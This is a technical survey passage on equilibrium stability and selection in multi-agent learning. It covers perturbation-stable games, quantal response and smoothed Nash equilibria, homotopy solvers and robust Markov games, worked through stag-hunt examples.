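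By contrast, a small change to equilibrium strategies gives players little to gain by deviating. Balcan and Braverman (2017) note in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* that in a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, if both players' strategies are within distance d of an exact equilibrium, neither player can gain more than 3d by changing strategy alone. Distance here is the probability a player would have to move between actions to match the equilibrium strategy.

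With three or more players, it can be computationally very hard to guarantee that an approximate equilibrium is close to an exact one. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) cites a result by Etessami and Yannakakis that in some games, this guarantee requires a tolerance so small that the number of bits needed to write it is exponential in the size of the game. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) considers estimating the probability that a player uses a given action in some exact equilibrium. Answering 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 1/2, but guaranteeing any smaller constant error appears to be much harder than finding an approximate equilibrium.

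Balcan and Braverman connect approximate equilibria to payoff errors in two-player games. They use well-supported approximate equilibria, a stricter kind in which every action a player uses must have an expected payoff within the tolerance of the best action's. Suppose a hunter uses the blunt spear, which is always 0.1 worse, half the time. The average loss is only 0.05, but the strategy is not well-supported at a tolerance of 0.05 because the blunt spear itself is 0.1 worse.

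Suppose each estimated payoff is within η of the true one. The estimates may overvalue the action that looks best by up to η and undervalue another by up to η, so the action that looks best is truly within 2η of the best. Every exact equilibrium of the estimated game is therefore a well-supported equilibrium of the true game with tolerance 2η. Conversely, any well-supported equilibrium with tolerance 2η can be made exact by changing each payoff by at most η. So solving the estimated game exactly guarantees no more than finding a well-supported equilibrium of the true game with tolerance 2η.

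### Games whose equilibria move only a little

Balcan and Braverman call a game (η, Δ)-**perturbation-stable** if, whenever each payoff changes by at most η, every equilibrium of the new game is within distance Δ of an equilibrium of the original. At α = 1, the game of Gonzales and colleagues is very stable in this sense, because each equilibrium moves by at most η when η is below 1/2.

Another example is a meeting game in which each player can stay home for a payoff of 1/2 or go to one of many meeting places, which pays 1 if the other player goes there too and 0 otherwise. A payoff error η below 1/12 moves equilibria by at most 4η. However, a solver that picks the meeting place with the highest estimated payoff can still jump from one place to another. Perturbation stability ensures that the solver's answer is close to some true equilibrium, but not necessarily to its previous answer.

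Stability can also make approximate equilibria easier to find. The general method of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta searches over lists of about log N / δ² actions, where N is the number of actions per player. Balcan and Braverman show that lists of about (Δ/δ)² log(1 + 1/Δ) log N actions are enough if every well-supported approximate equilibrium with tolerance δ lies within Δ of an exact equilibrium and the game doesn't have too many equilibria. For δ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.05, the factor in front of log N falls from 10,000 to about 76. The proof multiplies this by a constant of more than 3,000, so the result matters more for theory than for solving games in practice.

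The lists can be short because equilibrium strategies in such games put most of their probability on a few actions. If a player's probability were spread thinly over many actions, one could move some of it between actions without changing anyone's incentives by more than δ. That would produce an approximate equilibrium far from every exact one, which stability rules out. The search doesn't require Δ as an input, because it can try short lists first. It also tolerates payoff errors of up to δ/6.

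The gain is largest when equilibria move roughly in proportion to the error. Finding an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance that shrinks like a power of 1/N then takes quasi-polynomial time, whereas it is PPAD-hard in general. The gain disappears if equilibria can move by as much as 8δ^(1/4). For δ = 10⁻⁸ this distance is 0.08, and finding a δ-approximate equilibrium of such a game is as hard as finding one with tolerance 0.017 in an arbitrary game. The proof embeds the arbitrary game in a larger one whose players enter it only a small share of the time. All approximate equilibria of the larger game are therefore close together, even if they differ greatly within the embedded game.

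A user can't easily check whether a particular game is stable. Balcan and Braverman give a polynomial-time test for constant-sum games. It uses a strong version of stability, in which all approximate equilibria lie near a single exact one. They leave the question open for broader classes of games.

### How one switch spreads through the values

Some learning algorithms for Markov games, such as NQ-OVI, call a Nash solver on estimated Q-values at every stage of every episode. Gonzales and colleagues object that this makes the solver sensitive to errors the algorithm itself introduces.

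Backward induction passes back values, so a jump in strategy does no harm if the values barely change. With a single agent, a payoff error can change which action is best at a tie, but the best action's value never changes by more than the error. The same holds for the value of a two-player zero-sum game. It also holds for payoff dominance in the α game, where both pure equilibria pay about 1, provided both players switch together. In other general-sum games, the value can jump too.

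The ordinary stag hunt is such a game under risk dominance. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses 4 − 2 = 2, and one who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 2 − 0 = 2, so the rule is exactly at the point where its choice switches. The next example places this game in the forest from the earlier two-step example, but resting at the camp gives 1.5 instead of 3. Walking still gives no immediate payoff, and the hunters reach the forest only if both walk. The solver uses risk dominance at both steps, and the only error is in the estimated payoff from hare.

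| Estimated hare payoff | Choice in the forest | Value of the forest | Choice at the camp | Value at the camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | Stag | 4 | Walk | 4 |
| 2.01 | Hare | 2.01 | Rest | 1.5 |

With the lower estimate, a hunter loses 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 by being the only one to stop walking and 1.5 by being the only one to stop resting, so the rule chooses walking. With the higher estimate, the first loss falls to 2.01 − 1.5 = 0.51, so the rule chooses resting. A difference of 0.02 in one estimate changes the value at the camp by 2.5 and keeps the hunters out of the forest.

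If each hunter runs a solver on its own estimates, one may use 1.99 and the other 2.01. The first then walks while the second rests, and they receive 0 and 1.5, respectively. Their strategies don't form an equilibrium under either estimate.

Payoff dominance would select stag in both rows of the table, but a small payoff change can switch its selection too. Suppose a hunter could earn 3.99 by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag. Both hunting stag would still be an equilibrium, worth 4 to each. If the 3.99 rose to 4.01, it would no longer be an equilibrium, and both hunters would hunt hare and earn 2 each.

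More data makes the choice reliable only away from a switching point. If hare were truly worth 1.9, the rule would settle on stag once the error in that payoff fell below 0.1. At exactly 2, any remaining error can determine the choice. During learning, a switch in one state can also affect others. An algorithm of this type refits its Q-values in each episode, using current values to reassess past moves. When the forest's value drops from 4 to 2, the algorithm therefore assigns a lower value to every recorded walk from the camp. If states share parameters, as under linear function approximation, the estimates at other states change too, and some of their stage games may also cross switching points.

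In Overcooked, where two cooks must keep to a division of labour for many steps, Gonzales and colleagues found that NQ-OVI learned more slowly than their own method and got lower returns. They attribute the gap to inconsistent choices of equilibrium across stages and episodes. That fits the mechanism above, although lower returns alone don't establish the cause.

A simple fix is to keep the previous episode's equilibrium at each state for as long as it remains an equilibrium. In the forest, this would prevent the switch between stag and hare. But the result would then depend on where learning started, so agents trained separately could still settle on different equilibria. The fix also doesn't determine which equilibrium to choose at states the agents haven't visited before, or when the previous equilibrium no longer exists.

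## Allowing for mistakes: quantal response and smoothed Nash equilibria

Nash strategies jump because a perfectly rational player switches entirely to the better action, however small the difference. If players instead shift probability gradually toward the better action, a small payoff error changes each player's response only slightly. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) for such players. In a QRE, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes, and each player takes the others' mistakes into account.

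### Two routes to the logit rule

One way to model mistakes is to add noise to payoffs. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes a version in which a player calculates each action's average payoff against the others' actual play, adds a random error to each payoff, and picks the action with the highest total. The errors might be miscalculations or real preferences that the model leaves out.

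The other way is to give the player a reason to randomise. Suppose a player with expected payoffs uₐ chooses probabilities pₐ to maximise expected payoff plus ε times entropy:

Σ pₐuₐ − ε Σ pₐ log pₐ

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so the derivative uₐ − ε(log pₐ + 1) must be the same for every action. Therefore log pₐ equals uₐ/ε plus a constant, and since the probabilities sum to 1,

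pₐ = exp(uₐ/ε) / Σ exp(u_b/ε)

where the sum runs over all actions b. This is the logit rule. Noisy payoffs lead to the same formula if the errors are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution with scale ε. Most economists write the rule with a precision λ = 1/ε.

Under the logit rule, the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their payoffs. If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability 0.75, stag earns 3 and hare earns 2. At ε = 0.5, the hunter is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to choose stag as hare, so he or she hunts stag 88% of the time.

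That isn't yet an equilibrium, because the partner responds to the hunter in the same way. A QRE is a set of strategies in which every player's strategy is the logit response to the others'. At least one always exists because the responses change continuously with the strategies, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies.

As ε falls to zero, QREs can converge only to Nash equilibria. For positive ε, the logit strategy maximizes expected payoff plus ε times entropy. Always playing the best action has zero entropy, and no strategy over N actions has entropy above log N, so the logit strategy gives up at most ε log N in expected payoff. Every logit QRE of a one-shot game is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium with that tolerance. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.01, the tolerance is about 0.07.

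### The stag hunt at different temperatures

Let x be the probability that a hunter hunts stag. Stag earns 4x and hare earns 2, so the equilibrium condition is

x = 1/(1 + exp(−(4x − 2)/ε))

Both hunters must use the same x. If one hunted stag more often than the other, the logit rule would make the other hunt stag more often than the first, which is a contradiction.

The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve in x that is steepest at x = 0.5, where its slope is 1/ε. When ε is at least 1, the slope never exceeds 1, so the curve crosses the line y = x only once. When ε is below 1, the curve crosses the line three times.

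| Temperature ε | Equilibrium values of x |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.24, 0.5, 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.02, 0.5, 0.98 |

Low temperatures therefore leave the selection problem in place. Each hunter's response is smooth, but the equilibrium a solver selects can still jump. At ε = 0.5, a solver that selects the equilibrium closer to the risk-dominant one would return 0.98 if the estimated hare payoff were 1.99, and 0.02 if it were 2.01.

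A unique equilibrium can also be very sensitive to payoffs. For ε > 1, differentiating the equilibrium condition shows that x changes by 1/(4(ε − 1)) per unit change in the hare payoff when that payoff is near 2. An error of 0.01 in the payoff moves x by about 0.0025 at ε = 2 and 0.025 at ε = 1.1. At ε = 1, the equilibrium is still unique, but the change in x per unit change in payoff is unbounded near 2. For example, hare payoffs of 1.9 and 2.1 give x ≈ 0.75 and x ≈ 0.25. Keeping ε well above 1 therefore makes the strategies more stable.

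Multiplying all payoffs by 10 moves the threshold from 1 to 10. Rescaling every game to a common payoff range doesn't remove the problem, because games with the same range can have different thresholds. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.25 in the stag hunt and 0.5 in the earlier game where both players earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. Goeree and colleagues discuss a different rule, due to Luce, in which an action's probability is proportional to a power of its payoff. Under this rule, multiplying payoffs by 10 leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adding a constant to payoffs changes them, even though it doesn't change anyone's incentives.

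In any two-player game, the players converge to a unique QRE by repeatedly responding to each other if the temperature ε is above R/2, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. If one player's strategy changes by some amount, summed over actions, the other's logit response changes by at most R/(2ε) times as much. When ε is above R/2, each round of responses therefore shrinks any difference between two starting points. The matching game shows that no threshold below R/2 works for every game.

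The drawback is that players act very randomly. At any temperature above R/2, a player chooses the best action less than e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the worst one. If one of 1,000 actions earned R more than all the others, a player would choose it less than 1% of the time.

A lower temperature can be enough in a particular game, but finding it requires knowing the game. This is Mazumdar and colleagues' main complaint about QRE, and they add risk aversion to remove the dependence on payoffs. A game with only one Nash equilibrium can still have several logit equilibria at finite precision. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) shows this for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

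### Whether QRE can fit any behaviour

The choice of noise matters even more when QRE is used to predict what people will do. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that for any finite game, and any behaviour in which every action has positive probability, some noise distribution makes that behaviour a QRE. This remains true if the errors must have mean zero and be independent across actions, as long as their distributions can differ, or if they must be identically distributed but can be correlated.

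In the stag hunt, for example, stag earns 4 and hare earns 2 if the partner always hunts stag. Suppose the hunter makes no error about stag, but overvalues hare by 3 with probability 0.9 and undervalues it by 27 with probability 0.1. The average error is zero, yet the hunter chooses hare 90% of the time. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for QRE unless the researcher restricts the noise beforehand.

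Goeree and colleagues reply by placing four conditions on how players respond to payoffs:

- Every action has positive probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- Raising an action's payoff makes that action more likely.
- Actions with higher payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones.

The hunter above violates the last condition. Noisy payoffs satisfy all four if the errors can take any value and swapping the errors of two actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single normal distribution meet both requirements.

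These conditions have testable consequences. In one of Goeree and colleagues' examples, Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row gets 9 at Up–Left, 1 at Down–Right, and −1 otherwise. Column gets −1 at Up–Left and Down–Right, and 1 otherwise. Under the four conditions, Row must play Up more than half the time, and Column must play Left between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. Only a sixth of all possible pairs of frequencies meet both requirements. The conditions also imply that Row plays Up more often as Row's payoff at Up–Left grows. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time whatever that payoff is, because Column must be indifferent between Left and Right.

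The reply works less well in some other games. Haile and colleagues accept that the logit rule can be restrictive but warn that it may exclude little in a symmetric game with two actions. The stag hunt is an example. Solving the equilibrium condition for ε gives a positive temperature for every x other than 0.5, and x = 0.5 is an equilibrium at every temperature. A stag frequency of 90% fits ε = 0.73, and a frequency of 30% fits ε = 0.94. If the payoff for hare were 1.9, the rule would exclude only stag frequencies between 0.475 and 0.5.

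The objection is weaker when QRE is a design choice. A designer who fixes the regulariser and ε before training isn't explaining data. Those two choices determine which strategies qualify, and the designer still has to justify them.

### From one stage to many

In a Markov game, the players apply the logit rule to the stage game at each state, using Q-values as payoffs. With a finite horizon, backward induction works as before, with a QRE solver in place of the Nash solver. *Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method* (Eibelshäuser and Poensgen, 2019) defines the stationary version for discounted games and proves that every finite game has one. As precision grows without limit, these equilibria converge to stationary Nash equilibria.

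The definition doesn't specify what value to pass back from each state. A designer can pass back the expected reward alone or add the entropy term. Adding the entropy term makes players prefer states where they have more choices. A state with 1,000 equally good actions is worth 6.9ε more than a state with one such action, and the difference can build up over a long game. *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games* (2023) develops a related concept for boundedly rational players in general-sum Markov games where an affine reward function links the players.

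Mistakes at later steps also affect choices at earlier ones. In the hunters' camp, resting pays 3 and the hunters reach the forest only if both walk. Suppose ε is 0.5 at both steps and the hunters would play the stag-leaning equilibrium in the forest. Using expected rewards alone, the forest is worth 3.87 to each, so walking is better than resting if the partner is sure to walk. Even with such a partner, a logit hunter walks only 85% of the time. Against a partner who walks 85% of the time, walking is worth 3.30, so the hunter walks 65% of the time. If both walk 65% of the time, walking is worth 2.50, less than resting. The only QRE at the camp has each hunter resting more than 99% of the time. At ε = 0.1, there is a QRE in which both almost always walk.

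The temperature that guarantees uniqueness also rises with the horizon. In a 100-step game with rewards between 0 and 1, first-step payoffs can differ by up to 100, so the R/2 condition requires ε above 50. At ε = 50, an action that gives up 10 units of total reward, the maximum from ten steps, is still 82% as likely as the best one.

### Algorithms and their reach

QRE is easiest to compute in two-player zero-sum games. The first player maximises a payoff plus an entropy term, and the second minimises the same payoff minus its own entropy term. The combined objective is strictly concave in the first player's strategy and strictly convex in the second's, so it has exactly one saddle point at any positive temperature. Cen, Wei and Chi used this structure to design updates that shrink the policies' distance from the QRE by a constant factor per iteration, and extended them to zero-sum Markov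 games. Sokota and colleagues later obtained convergence at a similar rate with a simpler update that pulls each strategy toward a reference strategy.

In general-sum games the payoff terms don't cancel, and convergence usually requires extra structure or more noise. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras proved in 2023 that a smoothed form of Q-learning converges to a unique equilibrium in any one-shot game if the players explore enough. But exploration limits accuracy. In *Decentralized Learning for Stochastic Games* (2023), where each agent learns its own Q-values and chooses actions by the logit rule, longer episodes reduce the error from learning in episodes, but the error from logit exploration remains.

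An efficient method is unlikely to work at every temperature. Every logit QRE at temperature ε is an approximate Nash equilibrium with tolerance ε log N, so a fast solver for very low temperatures would also solve PPAD-hard problems. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) proves that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if only one of two players follows the logit rule and the other optimises exactly. The proof sets the temperature so low that the logit player also optimises almost exactly, so it doesn't show how hard the problem is at moderate temperatures.

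**Homotopy methods** avoid the need for a high final temperature by starting at infinite temperature, where the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose uniformly at random. The solver lowers the temperature slightly, predicts how the equilibrium will move, corrects the prediction and repeats. Sometimes the path of equilibria bends back, and the solver must let the temperature rise for a while to follow it. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen proved that in every finite discounted game a path leads from uniformly random play to a single stationary Nash equilibrium.

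The free software sGameSolver implements their method. In an example from the documentation, it solves a random game with 64 states, two players and four actions per player in 247 steps and 15 seconds. Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria* describes a similar solver for one-shot games. Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues (2023) developed another homotopy that uses logarithmic penalties to keep the path smooth and is also guaranteed to converge for all finite discounted games.

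These guarantees cover where the path ends, but they don't put a polynomial bound on the time needed to follow it. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) covers proofs that finding the specific equilibria some homotopy methods reach is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and probably harder than finding an arbitrary Nash equilibrium. A 15-second run on one random game is encouraging for games of that size, but it doesn't show how the method scales.

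The homotopy also selects among equilibria. Early on the path, players favor the action that does best against a partner who acts at random. In the stag hunt from sGameSolver's *Computing QRE for multiple lambdas*, a player who hunts stag gets 10 if the partner does too and 1 otherwise, while a player who hunts hare gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and 5 if the partner hunts hare. Against a random partner, stag averages 5.5 and hare 6.5, so the path leads to the equilibrium where both hunt hare, even though each would get twice as much if both hunted stag. *A Dynamic Homotopy Interpretation of Quantal Response Equilibrium Correspondences* proves that in two-player games with two actions per player, the main path ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium if the responses satisfy a monotonicity condition.

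The stag hunt with payoffs 4 and 2 is exactly tied, so the path stays at x = 0.5 for every ε and ends at the mixed Nash equilibrium. With a slightly lower hare payoff it would end at stag, and with a slightly higher one at hare, so following the path to low temperatures again makes the selected equilibrium jump after a small change in payoffs. Following this path also misses the other equilibria. sGameSolver's *Starting the solver at some equilibrium* explains that these are typically joined in pairs by separate paths, which a solver can follow only by starting from an equilibrium already found at one end.

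In games with hidden information or long sequences of moves, treating a whole plan as one action makes the number of actions grow exponentially with the number of decision points. A player with 20 decision points and two choices at each has over a million plans. *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) avoids listing every plan by reformulating logit QRE in terms of sequences of moves. For discounted general-sum Markov games, Zhang and Mazumdar prove tractability under monotonicity conditions when players are also risk-averse.

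### Smoothed Nash equilibrium

*Smooth Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) relaxes Nash equilibrium in a different way, by limiting how much probability a deviating player may put on any one action. A distribution over N actions is σ-smooth if no action has probability above 1/(σN), where σ lies between 1/N and 1. In a σ-smooth Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching to a σ-smooth distribution. At σ = 1/N the cap is 1, so the definition is the same as Nash equilibrium. At σ = 1 the only permitted deviation is to choose uniformly at random.

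With 1,000 actions and σ = 0.05, the cap is 0.02, so the best smooth deviation spreads its probability evenly over the 50 best actions. A player in equilibrium must earn at least the average payoff of those 50. This guarantee is useful when many actions are nearly as good as the best. But if one action has a payoff of 1 and all the others have 0, the guarantee is only 0.02.

The weak version of the equilibrium caps only the deviations, so every Nash equilibrium also qualifies. The strong version caps the equilibrium strategies too. In the stag hunt with σ = 0.625, the cap is 0.8. If both players hunt stag with probability 0.8, stag earns 3.2 against 2 for hare, so both would like to hunt stag more often but can't. This is a strong equilibrium, as are both hunting stag with probability 0.2 and both hunting stag with probability 0.5. There are three such equilibria at every σ below 1, and the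 outer two move toward 0.5 as the cap tightens. Smoothing therefore doesn't solve the selection problem that a high enough temperature solves for QRE. However, multiplying the payoffs by 10 doesn't change the exact equilibria.

The main benefit of smoothing is faster computation. The method of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta needs longer lists of actions as N grows, because it must keep every action's expected payoff accurate. Smooth deviations depend only on averages over many actions, so for a fixed number of players, lists of about log(1/σ)/δ² actions are enough, however large N is. Searching all these lists takes polynomial time.

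A randomised algorithm can avoid looking at most actions. A smooth equilibrium strategy can't concentrate on a few actions, so a large enough uniform sample of actions probably contains a suitable list, and the algorithm searches the sample for one. It estimates the best smooth deviation by drawing a second sample and averaging the top σ share of the payoffs. This finds a weak equilibrium in time that doesn't depend on N. To find a strong equilibrium, the algorithm starts from a weak one and uses linear programming to spread each strategy over more actions while keeping everyone's payoffs and incentives nearly the same.

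| Tolerance δ | Smoothness σ | Difficulty for a fixed number of players |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Weak: randomised, time independent of N. Strong: polynomial in N |
| Shrinks like a power of 1/N | 1/6 | PPAD-hard |
| Fixed and small | Shrinks like a power of 1/N | No polynomial-time algorithm, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD |

The bound on the number of payoffs to look up doesn't depend on N, but it can be very large. For two players with σ, δ and the probability of failure all at 0.1, it is about 3 × 10¹⁵, even with its hidden constant set to 1. That is fewer payoffs than the whole game contains only if each player has around 40 million actions or more.

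The theorems cover one-shot games, but backward induction extends them to a finite horizon. If each stage has a smooth equilibrium with tolerance δ, no player can gain more than Hδ over H steps by switching to a policy that is smooth at every state. But stage payoffs can have a range as large as H. To keep the total gain below a fixed share of the maximum total reward, the tolerance as a fraction of that range must then be H times smaller than in a one-shot game. The exponent in the running time contains the inverse square of this fraction, so it grows by a factor of H², or 100 for a ten-step game.

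Daskalakis and colleagues leave the use of smoothed equilibria in multi-agent reinforcement learning as an open question. Mazumdar and colleagues say they know of no decentralised way to compute these equilibria, so agents owned by different people would need a central solver that can look up everyone's payoffs.

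## Guarding against a wrong model or an unexpected opponent

The players in a QRE make mistakes, but each responds to the others' exact mistake rates and has no protection if those rates are wrong. A player can guard against an environment that differs from the model, or against other players who don't act as the equilibrium predicts. Protection against the first can leave a player fully exposed to the second.

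*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car approaching a family who want to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family waits. If the family crosses anyway, the car's payoff is −50 and the family's is −100.

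Suppose the car's designers don't know how icy the road is, so they make the car plan for the worst possible ice. Ice matters only if the family crosses. The car still assigns zero probability to the family crossing, so it maintains its speed. A car that allows for a 5% chance of an unexpected crossing slows down, even if its model of the road is exact.

### Robust Markov games

A robust Markov game replaces the transition probabilities with a set of possible ones. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) builds this set around a nominal model P⁰, such as a simulator. Player i considers every distribution over next states within a radius βᵢ of the nominal one, and each player can choose its own radius. (The paper's symbol for the radius is σ, which the previous section used for smoothness.) A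 player's robust value is the lowest value that any model in its set gives it. In a robust Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its robust value by changing its policy alone. Robust correlated equilibria and CCEs replace values with robust values in the same way.

The set is **rectangular** if the worst case at one state and joint action doesn't restrict the worst case at another. This can be too pessimistic, because real errors often share a cause. If the car's brakes are better than expected on one street, they are probably better on the next street too, but a rectangular set lets the worst case combine good brakes here with bad brakes there. In return, the player can find the worst case one step at a time, using the robust Bellman equation:

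Vᵢ(s) = Σ π(**a** | s) [ rᵢ(s, **a**) + min Σ P(s′) Vᵢ(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over joint actions, and the minimum over distributions P within βᵢ of P⁰(· | s, **a**).

Suppose the path from the hunters' camp is unreliable. If both walk, they reach the forest with probability 0.7, where they both hunt stag and earn 4 each. With probability 0.2 they reach a meadow worth 2 each, and with probability 0.1 they get lost and earn 0. Under the nominal model, walking together is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.2 to each hunter. Resting earns 3, so both walking is an equilibrium.

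Now suppose each hunter plans for the worst distribution within total-variation distance 0.1, meaning one that moves at most 0.1 of the probability. The worst case moves 0.1 from the forest to getting lost, which gives probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Walking is then worth 2.8, less than resting, so both hunters rest.

When there are many states, Shi and colleagues use an equivalent calculation that searches over one number, a ceiling c on the next-state values. For each c, the calculation caps the values at c, averages them under the nominal model, and subtracts β times the difference between c and the lowest value. The largest result is the worst-case value. Here the best ceiling is 4, which gives 3.2 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.8 again.

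### What model uncertainty leaves unsolved

Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a game between a fisherman and law enforcement. The game's state is the number of times the fisherman has been punished, and the fisherman loses the licence when it reaches 100. They compare two cities whose models differ only in one parameter, which is 0.049 in one and 0.051 in the other. The Nash solutions lead to no punishment in one city and a revoked licence in the other, while the robust solution is the same in both.

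That doesn't hold in general. Once the worst-case values are known, each stage is an ordinary game with robust Q-values as payoffs, and the solver still has to choose among its Nash equilibria. For example, the stag hunt in the forest keeps its three equilibria at the last step, because no transitions remain. The robust game also has its own switching points. At β = 0.05, walking from the camp is worth exactly 3 in the worst case, so a tiny change in the estimated probabilities can change what the hunters do.

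Robustness can create new equilibria. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, give an example with two competing firms. The nominal game has one equilibrium, in which the firms act alike, but the robust version can have several, including some in which they act differently. They also prove that every robust equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the nominal game, where the tolerance is what a player could gain by being less uncertain while the others' actions stay fixed. Conversely, every approximate Nash equilibrium is a robust equilibrium for some choice of uncertainty set. Calling a policy robust therefore means little unless the designer fixes that set beforehand.

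### Existence and sample bounds

Robust Nash equilibria exist under mild conditions if the game has a finite horizon or discounts future rewards. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) proves this for finite horizons, allowing uncertainty about both rewards and transitions. Its uncertainty sets are rectangular across states, but the worst cases for different joint actions at the same state can depend on each other. Kardeş and colleagues proved in 2011 that discounted games have stationary robust equilibria.

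To learn such an equilibrium, Shi and colleagues sample every joint action at every state and step equally often, estimate the nominal model, and apply the robust Bellman equation backward from the last step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples is

S · H³ · (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) · min(H, 1/β) / δ²

where S is the number of states, H the horizon, Aᵢ the number of actions of player i, β the smallest radius any player uses, and δ the tolerance. The same bound covers robust Nash equilibria, correlated equilibria and CCEs.

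More caution, meaning a larger radius β, can reduce the number of samples needed. The imagined environment can always send a share β of the probability to the worst next state, which leaves at most 1 − β for better ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap between a player's best and worst robust values therefore stays below 1/β, however long the game is. Values in a smaller range take fewer samples to estimate. In a 100-step game, a radius of 0.1 for every player reduces the last factor in the numerator from 100 to 10.

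Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every algorithm. It has the same form, except that the size of the largest action set replaces the product of the sizes of all action sets. For ten players with five actions each, the two bounds differ by a factor of about two million. The method is therefore close to optimal in the number of states, the horizon and the tolerance, but possibly very far from optimal in the number of players.

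In *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) learn robust Nash equilibria from a fixed record of past play. Their bound for general-sum games grows with the sum of the players' action counts, A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ, rather than the product. But it also includes a coefficient that measures how poorly the record covers the situations that matter when a player deviates.

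For two players with 100 actions each, the sum of the action counts is 200 and the product is 10,000. If the record covers all joint actions evenly, Li and colleagues set the coefficient to 100, and multiplying it by the sum gives 20,000, twice the product. The saving appears only when the record concentrates on useful situations. The bound also requires a minimum amount of data, which grows as the rarest recorded combination of state and joint action gets rarer.

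Another way to reduce the number of samples is to settle for a robust CCE. Ma and colleagues did this in 2023 with a decentralised, robust version of V-learning. When there are too many states to list, learning requires further assumptions. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies general-sum games whose rewards and transitions are linear in a small number of features.

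### Reward uncertainty as a regulariser

McMahan and colleagues show that uncertainty about rewards is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from each player's payoff. When all players' strategies are fixed, a player's worst-case payoff equals its nominal payoff minus the most that reward errors in the uncertainty set could reduce it. This loss depends only on the strategies, so it acts as a regulariser. A robust Nash equilibrium is therefore exactly a Nash equilibrium of the nominal game with this regulariser, and the same holds at every state of a Markov game.

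For example, suppose a hunter knows only that, for each action of the partner, the squared errors in the payoffs for stag and hare add up to at most β². If the hunter chooses stag with probability p, the errors can lower the hunter's expected payoff by at most β√(p² + (1 − p)²). When β = 1, they can lower it by 1 if the hunter always makes the same choice, but by only 0.71 if the hunter mixes evenly, because the errors have to be spread over both actions.

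If the partner hunts stag half the time, both actions have a nominal payoff of 2, and an ordinary hunter is indifferent between them. The robust hunter strictly prefers an even mix, which guarantees 1.29, while either action alone guarantees only 1. Like entropy, this penalty makes the hunter's response change gradually as the partner's strategy changes. It doesn't determine which equilibrium to play, since the stag hunt still has the same three equilibria at β = 1.

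The equivalence also covers the entropy term used in QRE. McMahan and colleagues derive this term from a set of errors that depends on the player's own strategy, but a fixed set works too. Suppose a player with N actions and temperature ε allows for any losses ℓ, one per action, for which exp(ℓ/ε) averages at most 1 over the actions. In the worst case, an action played with probability p is worth ε log(Np) less than its nominal payoff, so actions played more often than 1/N lose value and those played less often gain it. The resulting penalty is the entropy term, up to a constant. The protection is limited because no action can lose more than ε log N, which is 0.35 for a hunter at ε = 0.5.

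### Why even zero-sum games become hard

The equivalence lets any solver for regularised games find robust equilibria, but fast solvers exist only for some regularised games. Finding a robust equilibrium in a general-sum game is PPAD-hard because the set of errors may contain only zero, which leaves an ordinary game. McMahan and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-hard even for two-player zero-sum games with a single state and a single step.

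The proof uses the fact that the two players can fear different errors. Consider a game in which both hunters earn 0 whatever they do, so it is zero-sum. Suppose each fears losing up to 4 when hunting stag alone and up to 2 when hunting hare, but nothing when both hunt stag. In the worst case, each faces the stag hunt with 4 subtracted from every payoff. Subtracting a constant doesn't change either hunter's incentives, so the robust equilibria of this game are the equilibria of the stag hunt. The same construction turns any two-player general-sum game into a robust zero-sum one.

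McMahan and colleagues also identify uncertainty sets that avoid the problem. If a player's penalty is the sum of a term in its own strategy and a term in the opponent's, the second term doesn't affect the player's choice, because the player can't change it. The robust game then has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game in which each player has its own regulariser. If the terms are strongly convex and easy to compute, backward induction solves this game in polynomial time. The set based on squared errors qualifies, since its penalty depends only on the hunter's own strategy. In the empty game, what a hunter fears depends on the combination of both actions, so the penalty can't be split into separate terms for each player.

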